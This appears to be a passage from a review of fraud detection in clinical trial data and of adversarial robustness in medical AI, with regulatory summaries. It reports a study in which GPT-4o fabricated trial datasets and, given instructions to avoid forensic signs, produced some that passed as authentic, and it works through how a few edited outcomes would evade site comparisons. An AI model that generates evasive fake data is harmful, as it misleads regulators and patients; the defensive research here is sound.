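A person who invents 200 patients has to keep track of many relationships in the data at once, but a language model can write a program to do this. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, tested whether datasets made this way would pass a forensic examination. According to *Fighting AI with AI*, a post on a team member's blog, they asked GPT-4o in November 2024 for 12 datasets from three fictional trials of eye treatments. They examined these for signs of fabrication, then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding those signs in 12 more datasets.

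The first 12 datasets failed about a third of the tests. The most common fault was a correlation below 0.1 between measurements that should have been related, and some datasets also had suspiciously shaped distributions. The refined datasets failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), which is about as often as genuine data would fail if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic.

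This changed quickly. An earlier post on the same blog, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, examined a dataset from an older model and argued that a credible fake was much harder to produce than news reports had suggested. Models have improved greatly since November 2024, so the share that would pass today is probably higher than a third.

Fabricated records can easily match a published table. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics for 12 variables and asked each to generate records for 1,000 patients with hip fractures. One model's averages typically differed from the targets by 0.027 standard deviations, and another's by 0.164. The summaries didn't include correlations between the variables, so the models had to generate data without those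 targets. Someone with access to a real trial's data could copy the correlations as well, or alter a few real patients' records and leave the rest of the data's structure intact.

### Evidence from outside the table

If the numbers look right, investigators need to check where they came from. In source data verification, a monitor compares the trial's dataset with the original hospital records or laboratory reports. Investigators can also check the audit trail, a log of who entered or changed each value and when. If someone changed a value from 8.1 to 7.1, the new value may be plausible, but the log should still contain the original.

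The main international standard, ICH E6, covers both. Galio (2026), in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, notes that the US regulator issued its final version of the latest revision in September 2025. In the European Union, the main part took effect in July 2025. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European regulator's edition, includes these requirements:

- Monitors should check that the most important data match the source. They can use samples, and should adjust the sample if they find problems.
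- Central monitoring may replace some site visits or stand on its own. Monitors should look for "unexpected lack of variability" and possible manipulation, but the guideline prescribes no particular statistical test.
- Systems should keep the first entry and every later change, and nobody should disable the audit trail.
- The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the captured data, because it could then make changes that nobody could detect.
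- Changes after unblinding, when the sponsor learns who received which treatment, should be exceptional. The investigator should authorise them and the trial report should disclose them.

These rules address the sponsor's opportunity to edit a dataset much more directly than statistics can. They are weaker if the first entry is false, because the source then agrees with the dataset and the log contains no change. In ESPS2, blood samples confirmed the fraud at one centre. They had supposedly come from hundreds of patients but were mixtures of blood from a few people.

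### A few plausible records

The ESPS2 fraud involved 6% of the patients, but excluding them hardly changed the trial's result because the false data affected all the arms alike. In Kim's audit of the smoking survey, adding 1% of well-chosen records could move an estimate by three standard errors. A few records chosen for their effect could therefore distort an estimate more than a large fraud unrelated to treatment, and leave fewer traces.

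Suppose a diabetes trial has 400 patients at 20 sites, with ten patients per arm at each, and HbA1c has a standard deviation of 1 point. Someone at the sponsor lowers the final HbA1c of one treated patient per site by 1 point. The drug's apparent benefit grows by 0.1 points, or one standard error, which would turn a benefit of 0.1 (P = 0.32) into one of 0.2 (P = 0.046). Each site's average falls by only 0.05 points, while chance typically moves it by 0.22. Comparing sites would not reveal the change, because it is the same at all of them. de Viron and colleagues warn that their method can lose sensitivity once more than 20% of a trial's data share a fault, because it relies on normal sites for comparison.

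The baseline test would find nothing either, because it uses only measurements taken before treatment. A search for repeated rows would also find nothing, because the edits don't duplicate any records.

Comparing the dataset with its source records is much more likely to reveal the edits. If monitors check a random tenth of the final HbA1c values against the laboratory's reports, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 edits. With five edits the chance is 41%, and a single mismatch could be mistaken for a typing error. Checking every value of the main outcome would find all the edits, provided that the laboratory sends its reports directly to the monitors.

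| Manipulation | Most promising check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invented patients at a few sites | Comparison of sites | Tested: 3 to 6 of 7 planted sites found, with many false alarms |
| A whole dataset from a language model | Correlations and shapes of distributions | Tested: 4 of 12 refined datasets passed |
| A few outcomes edited after entry | Audit trail and source data | Inference |
| A few outcomes falsified at first entry | Repeat tests or stored samples | Inference, though samples exposed the mass fraud in ESPS2 |
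| Real patients selected for an external control group | A list of all eligible patients, fixed before anyone sees their outcomes | Inference |

In the experiments that Cragg and colleagues reviewed, researchers planted invented or atypical data, not records chosen to change the treatment effect. Kim measured how far chosen records could move an estimate but did not test whether trial monitors could find them. The 43 invented patients in the lung-disease trial are the closest test so far, but they were clustered at seven sites, which made them more likely to be found by comparing sites.

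Selecting real patients for an external control group is the hardest of these manipulations to detect, because every record is true and matches its source. A second annex to ICH E6(R3), which takes effect in the European Union in January 2027, covers trials that use records from ordinary care, including as external controls. It requires these data to be fit for their purpose. To judge that, a regulator would have to see which patients the sponsor left out as well as those it included.

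## Which defences make clinical models harder to fool, and what do regulators require?

Detectors and data checks look for existing alterations. Developers can also make a model less sensitive to small changes, and hospitals and trials can organise their work so that one false value does less harm. Adversarial training has the best record against attackers, but in one test on ECGs it cut accuracy on unaltered recordings from 80% to 58%. Regulators have begun to mention such attacks, but they do not specify how much resistance is enough in any of the main texts.

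### Training on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training replaces each patient's loss with the worst loss that any permitted change could cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in S}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The maximum is the attack described in the first section, and the minimum is ordinary model training. The computer attacks a batch of training inputs, adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered versions, and then attacks the next batch using the new $\theta$. An attack with ten gradient steps adds ten gradient calculations to every adjustment, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

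Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) point out in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* that $S$, the set of permitted changes, can be hard to choose. If $S$ is too large, the model learns to ignore real differences between patients, as can happen in the search for subgroups.

For a logistic model the inner maximum has an exact solution. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $z$ is the log-odds and $w_j$ are the weights, the worst-case loss is

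$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(yz-\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\right)}\Big).$$

In the three-covariate risk model, the absolute weights add up to 2.5, so a budget of 0.15 reduces every patient's margin $yz$ by 0.375. Smaller weights reduce this penalty, so adversarial training favours them. Statisticians already shrink weights to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset, so adversarial training can sometimes make a model more accurate for ordinary patients.

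### Health records: help with new groups of patients

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, used altered records to adapt models trained on one group of patients to another. They divided the patients in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database, by sex and at age 60. They trained a logistic model on one group, then retrained it on the other with a penalty that kept the new weights close to the old ones. Retraining therefore requires the first group's model but not that group's records.

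Adding altered records to the first group's training data improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered three prediction tasks and four directions of transfer between groups. Adding altered records for the second group as well brought a further improvement in nine. Even without retraining, a model that predicts death in hospital did better on women after adversarial training on men, with an AUC of 0.828 compared with 0.799 after ordinary training.

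These gains are probably overstated. For the comparison without retraining, Yu's team tried several weights for the altered records and reported the best result. They also removed the usual penalty on large model weights from all their models, which slightly worsened performance. Adversarial training has a similar effect to that penalty, so restoring the penalty might have achieved much of the improvement. The team never attacked the finished models, so their results show better transfer between groups, not resistance to tampering.

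*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) continues in this direction with a method for keeping models accurate as medical practice changes. The method predicted suicide risk from records that a Boston hospital network collected between 2005 and 2021, a period that included a change of coding system and the pandemic. Records from Duke University's hospitals served as an outside check. The method's performance stayed more stable over time than that of competing methods. The changes over this period were not attempts to fool a model, so this stability is not evidence that the method can resist an attacker.

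The effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on the data. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), it slightly improved a model that sorts medical papers by study design. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a loss of accuracy on ordinary images as a usual side effect. The ECG results below include a negligible loss and a very large one.

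### Three networks that fail differently

A group of networks, called an ensemble, can average its members' outputs and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails if the same noise misleads all of them. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) tested two ways to make three networks rely on different features of a heart trace.

The first, decorrelation, trains the networks one after another. While a new network is learning, the computer tests how well a linear regression can predict its internal features from those of an earlier network. If the regression explains a share $R^2$ of their variation, training adds the penalty

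$$-\lambda\log(1-R^2), \qquad \lambda=0.2 .$$

The penalty is 0.46 for an $R^2$ of 0.9 but only 0.02 for an $R^2$ of 0.1. The other method, Fourier partitioning, splits the trace by frequency. One network receives the whole trace, and the other two receive complementary sets of frequencies, so noise confined to one set can't reach both of those two networks.

The ensemble's uncertainty score measures disagreement:

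$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}H(p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the list of probabilities from network $k$, $\bar p$ is the average of these lists across the networks, and the entropy $H$ is large when the probabilities are spread evenly. With two possible rhythms, the score is zero if all three networks give atrial fibrillation a probability of 90%, and 0.33 if one of them gives it 10% instead.

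Wiedeman and Wang used two datasets, one of single-lead traces in four classes and one of 12-lead traces in nine. The table gives accuracy before and after projected gradient descent attacks.

| Ensemble | Single-lead, unaltered | Budget 10 | Budget 50 | 12-lead, unaltered | Budget 0.025 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 67% | 3% | 80% | 33% | 13% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 86% | 59% | 6% | 80% | 24% | 9% |
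| Adversarially trained | 83% | 79% | 53% | 58% | 40% | 22% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80% | 77% | 59% | 58% | 46% | 34% |

(The two datasets use different voltage scales, so their budgets are not comparable.)

Only adversarial training made the ensembles much harder to fool. Its protection weakened as attacks grew beyond the limit used in training (10 for single-lead traces and 0.025 for 12-lead ones). It also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary 12-lead traces, which Wiedeman and Wang attribute to networks too small for such complex data. Adversarial training added two hours to the roughly six needed to train each network, whereas decorrelation added ten minutes.

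Under attack, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble was often wrong, but its members usually disagreed when it was. On single-lead traces attacked with a budget of 50, it marked 68% of its wrong answers as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with 16% for the ordinary ensemble and 23% for the adversarially trained one. On unaltered traces it marked only 20% of its mistakes, so a hospital that relied on this score would miss most ordinary errors.

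The attack targeted each of the three networks in turn but was not designed to evade the uncertainty score. It pushed each network away from the right answer but not towards the same wrong one, and with four or nine classes their wrong answers could easily differ. An attacker who knew about the score would steer all three towards the same false rhythm. Until someone tests such an attack, the 68% figure applies only to attackers who don't know how the score works.

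The published results for the adversarially trained ensemble on 12-lead traces also need checking. The figures for jagged and smooth attacks match to two decimal places on every measure, which suggests a copying mistake.

### A guarantee from random noise

A model that survives every attack in a test might still fail against a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The method adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to any unmodified classifier.

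Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every covariate, and the model gives its most common answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Changing the patient's covariates by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share can fall. In the worst case, the model's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, and the share falls to

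$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With two classes, the answer cannot change while this share stays above one half, so the certified radius is

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With noise of 0.25 and a share of 0.90, the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$ standard deviations. For more than two classes, *Position* (2025) gives the radius as $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest shares, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The paper also cautions that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

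The formula can be checked on the patient in the first section with a risk of 57%, who was 0.20 standard deviations from the boundary in Euclidean distance. With noise of 0.25, about 78% of the noisy copies would stay on the high-risk side, and the formula gives a radius of 0.20, equal to the true distance. For curved boundaries, the guaranteed radius is usually smaller than the true distance.

In a set of laboratory values, all the changes together must fit within the radius:

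| Number of values changed, by equal amounts | Guaranteed change in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 standard deviations |
| 4 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.08 |

If sodium has a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L among the patients, the guarantee covers a change of about 1 mmol/L when every other value stays the same. If 16 values change, it covers only 0.24 mmol/L in sodium. US laboratory rules allow errors of up to 4 mmol/L, so the guarantee would not cover every error those rules allow. More noise could give a larger radius, but it would also hide more of the differences between patients.

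The share $p$ is an estimate, so the calculation uses a cautious lower limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. Certification often takes thousands of model runs per patient. *RRISE* (2026) replaces them with a single run of a second model trained to predict the result. For a trial with a few hundred patients and a small model, the original method would be fast enough.

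This scheme works poorly for categorical fields. Adding noise to "diabetes: 0" might produce 0.13, which is not a valid value. If 10% of patients have diabetes, changing the field from 0 to 1 moves it 3.3 standard deviations, about ten times the radius above, so the certificate doesn't cover a wrong diagnosis in the record. Noise can instead switch categories at random, and the guarantee then holds for up to a certain number of altered fields. But this count weights all fields equally, even though changing one field can turn the record into that of a very different patient. Independent noise also breaks the links between fields, such as weight and BMI.

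The same mathematics could limit how far an estimated treatment effect moves. Suppose the earlier patient's predicted probabilities of a good outcome, 0.9 with treatment and 0.2 without it, are both averages over noisy copies with $\sigma=0.25$. A change of 0.1 standard deviations could then lower the first to no less than 0.81 and raise the second to no more than 0.33, so the estimated benefit would stay above 0.48. A neighbour with an estimated benefit of 0.2 would have to be at least 0.2 standard deviations away. This is an arithmetic illustration, and no one has validated the method on trial data.

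Certificates also have limits. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images, but it adds noise only to the image, so the guarantee doesn't cover rewording the question. A stable answer can also be wrong, and someone who can type any number into a record can make changes larger than the certified radius.

### Cheaper protection for a trial's table

Checks at data entry can reject impossible values and ask staff to confirm unlikely ones. Unlikely values should not be rejected automatically, because the sickest patients often have the most extreme results. An entry form could also calculate BMI from height and weight, so there would be no separate BMI field to alter. These checks stop careless edits, but CaFA's attacks showed that careful edits that follow the rules can get past them.

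Repeating a measurement and taking the median helps protect against both accidental errors and tampering. If a patient's systolic readings are 138 and 141 and someone enters a third as 120, the average falls to 133 but the median is 138. An attacker would have to alter two of the three readings to move the median far. Because repeats take time, a trial should reserve them for values where a realistic error would change the model's advice.

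Using fewer inputs limits the damage from many small changes. Suppose a logistic model has five independent covariates with weights of 0.5 and 20 with weights of 0.1. The 20 weak covariates account for 14% of the variance in patients' log-odds, but for 44% of the largest shift an attacker could produce by changing every covariate by the same amount. Dropping them would lose little information and remove almost half of that shift. It would do more harm if the weak covariates mattered greatly for a few patients.

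Doctors can review unstable predictions. The earlier model had ten covariates, weights of 0.3 and measurement errors of 0.2 standard deviations. For that model, a rule that refers everyone whose label could flip in the worst case would cover estimated risks from 35% to 65%. A rule based on twice the typical random error would cover only 41% to 59%. The narrower rule suits accidental error and would save doctors' time.

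Wiedeman and Wang simulated a system in which each ensemble kept the cases it was most certain about and referred the rest to doctors, who they assumed were always right. Half the data was unaltered and half was attacked at various strengths. On 12-lead ECG traces, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble left the fewest errors overall, but the ordinary ensemble did slightly better on unaltered traces alone.

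Referring only uncertain cases for review misses confident wrong answers, such as those in Finlayson's 2018 experiments. A trial can reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of confident cases to an independent reader. If 20 of 1,200 scans are altered and the reader checks a random 5% of all scans, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one altered scan.

### Tests against informed attackers, and for different patients

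Like detectors, these defences need tests against adaptive attackers. Wiedeman and Wang write that early defences hid a network's gradient and stopped only weak attackers. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) takes a common shortcut in testing one of its three defences, which blurs an altered image before the model classifies it. The test doesn't let the attacker search for noise that survives the blur.

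| Defence | Test against an attacker who knows the defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, attacks followed the trained networks' own gradients | Computation, and often accuracy |
| Decorrelated ensemble | In part, since attacks ignored the uncertainty score | Three networks to train and run |
| Randomised smoothing | Unnecessary within the certified radius | Many model runs, and a small radius |
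| Blurring images | No | Lost detail |
| Range and consistency checks | In part, through attacks that obey mined rules | Queries about unusual patients |
| Referral of uncertain cases | No | Doctors' time |

There is little evidence on whether these defences protect all patients equally. Yu and colleagues found that the best weight for altered records was 0.1 when a model trained on men was tested on men, but 0.3 when it was tested on women. Adversarial training on all patients together slightly worsened predictions for those under 60. Both findings concern ordinary accuracy, and resistance to attack could vary differently between groups.

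These defences probably work less well for children. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) notes that researchers have validated them on adults, whose hearts differ from those of children with congenital heart disease. Its method makes altered copies only of borderline ECG traces and keeps them similar to real ones. The choice of perturbation budget can also create inequality. A change in creatinine that is small compared with the variation among adults can be large for a young child, whose normal level is much lower. Developers should therefore base budgets on measurement error and report how many patients in each group get a different answer when their data change within the budget.

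### What EU law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their use. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Developers must document their tests and security measures, but the article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, attack method or pass mark.

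The same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear how far this duty extends to a sponsor's or hospital's own authorised staff. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A model that a sponsor builds only to analyse its own trial may therefore be exempt, but a commercial device that measures tumours in the same trial would not be.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment removed machinery from the list of products the Act applies to directly but kept medical devices on it. The European Commission may limit particular requirements where a product's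 own legislation gives equal protection.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development. Developers therefore have no official standard that turns Article 15 into specific tests. The amendment also confirms that a product can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but that law excludes medical devices.

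### What the FDA and EMA ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs. The FDA asks sponsors to define the question the model will help answer, judge the risk from a wrong answer, and then plan and report tests in proportion to that risk. The evidence includes the quality of the data, the model's performance and the uncertainty of its predictions. The draft doesn't mention adversarial examples, but sponsors could include worst-case tests in their plans.

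The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, updated in June 2025, is more demanding about attackers in general. The FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model, a security risk assessment and the results of security tests, including attempts to break in, but the guidance concentrates on conventional software weaknesses. A separate FDA draft on devices that contain AI, from January 2025, lists data poisoning and "model evasion" among the threats a manufacturer should consider.

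In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. These short, general principles call for traceable data, testing suited to the model's purpose and monitoring during use, but they do not mention adversarial examples or prescribe a test for them.

| Text | Names adversarial examples? | Evidence on robustness |
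|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Documented measures and tests, with no set threshold |
| FDA draft on AI in drug decisions | No | A plan and report in proportion to the model's risk |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | No | Threat model, risk assessment and security tests |
| FDA draft on devices with AI | Yes, as "model evasion" | Security controls and tests that cover the AI functions |
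| FDA and EMA joint principles | No | Testing suited to the purpose, with no specific method |

In drug trials, ICH E6(R3)'s rules on audit trails and source data protect more directly against altered records than any of these texts. Those rules do not show whether a model is fragile, and neither do ordinary performance figures. Mercolli and colleagues trained a network to outline livers on CT scans, and it matched the correct outlines well on new patients, but noise that was hard to see visibly spoiled an outline.

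They want vendors to tell hospitals which threat model they used and how the system performed in robustness tests. The hospital would then map the steps in its own work, consider how each could fail, and add checks where a failure would do the most harm. Radiotherapy departments already manage complex equipment this way. For a trial that uses a model to measure tumours, the map would run from the scanner to the measurement recorded in the dataset.
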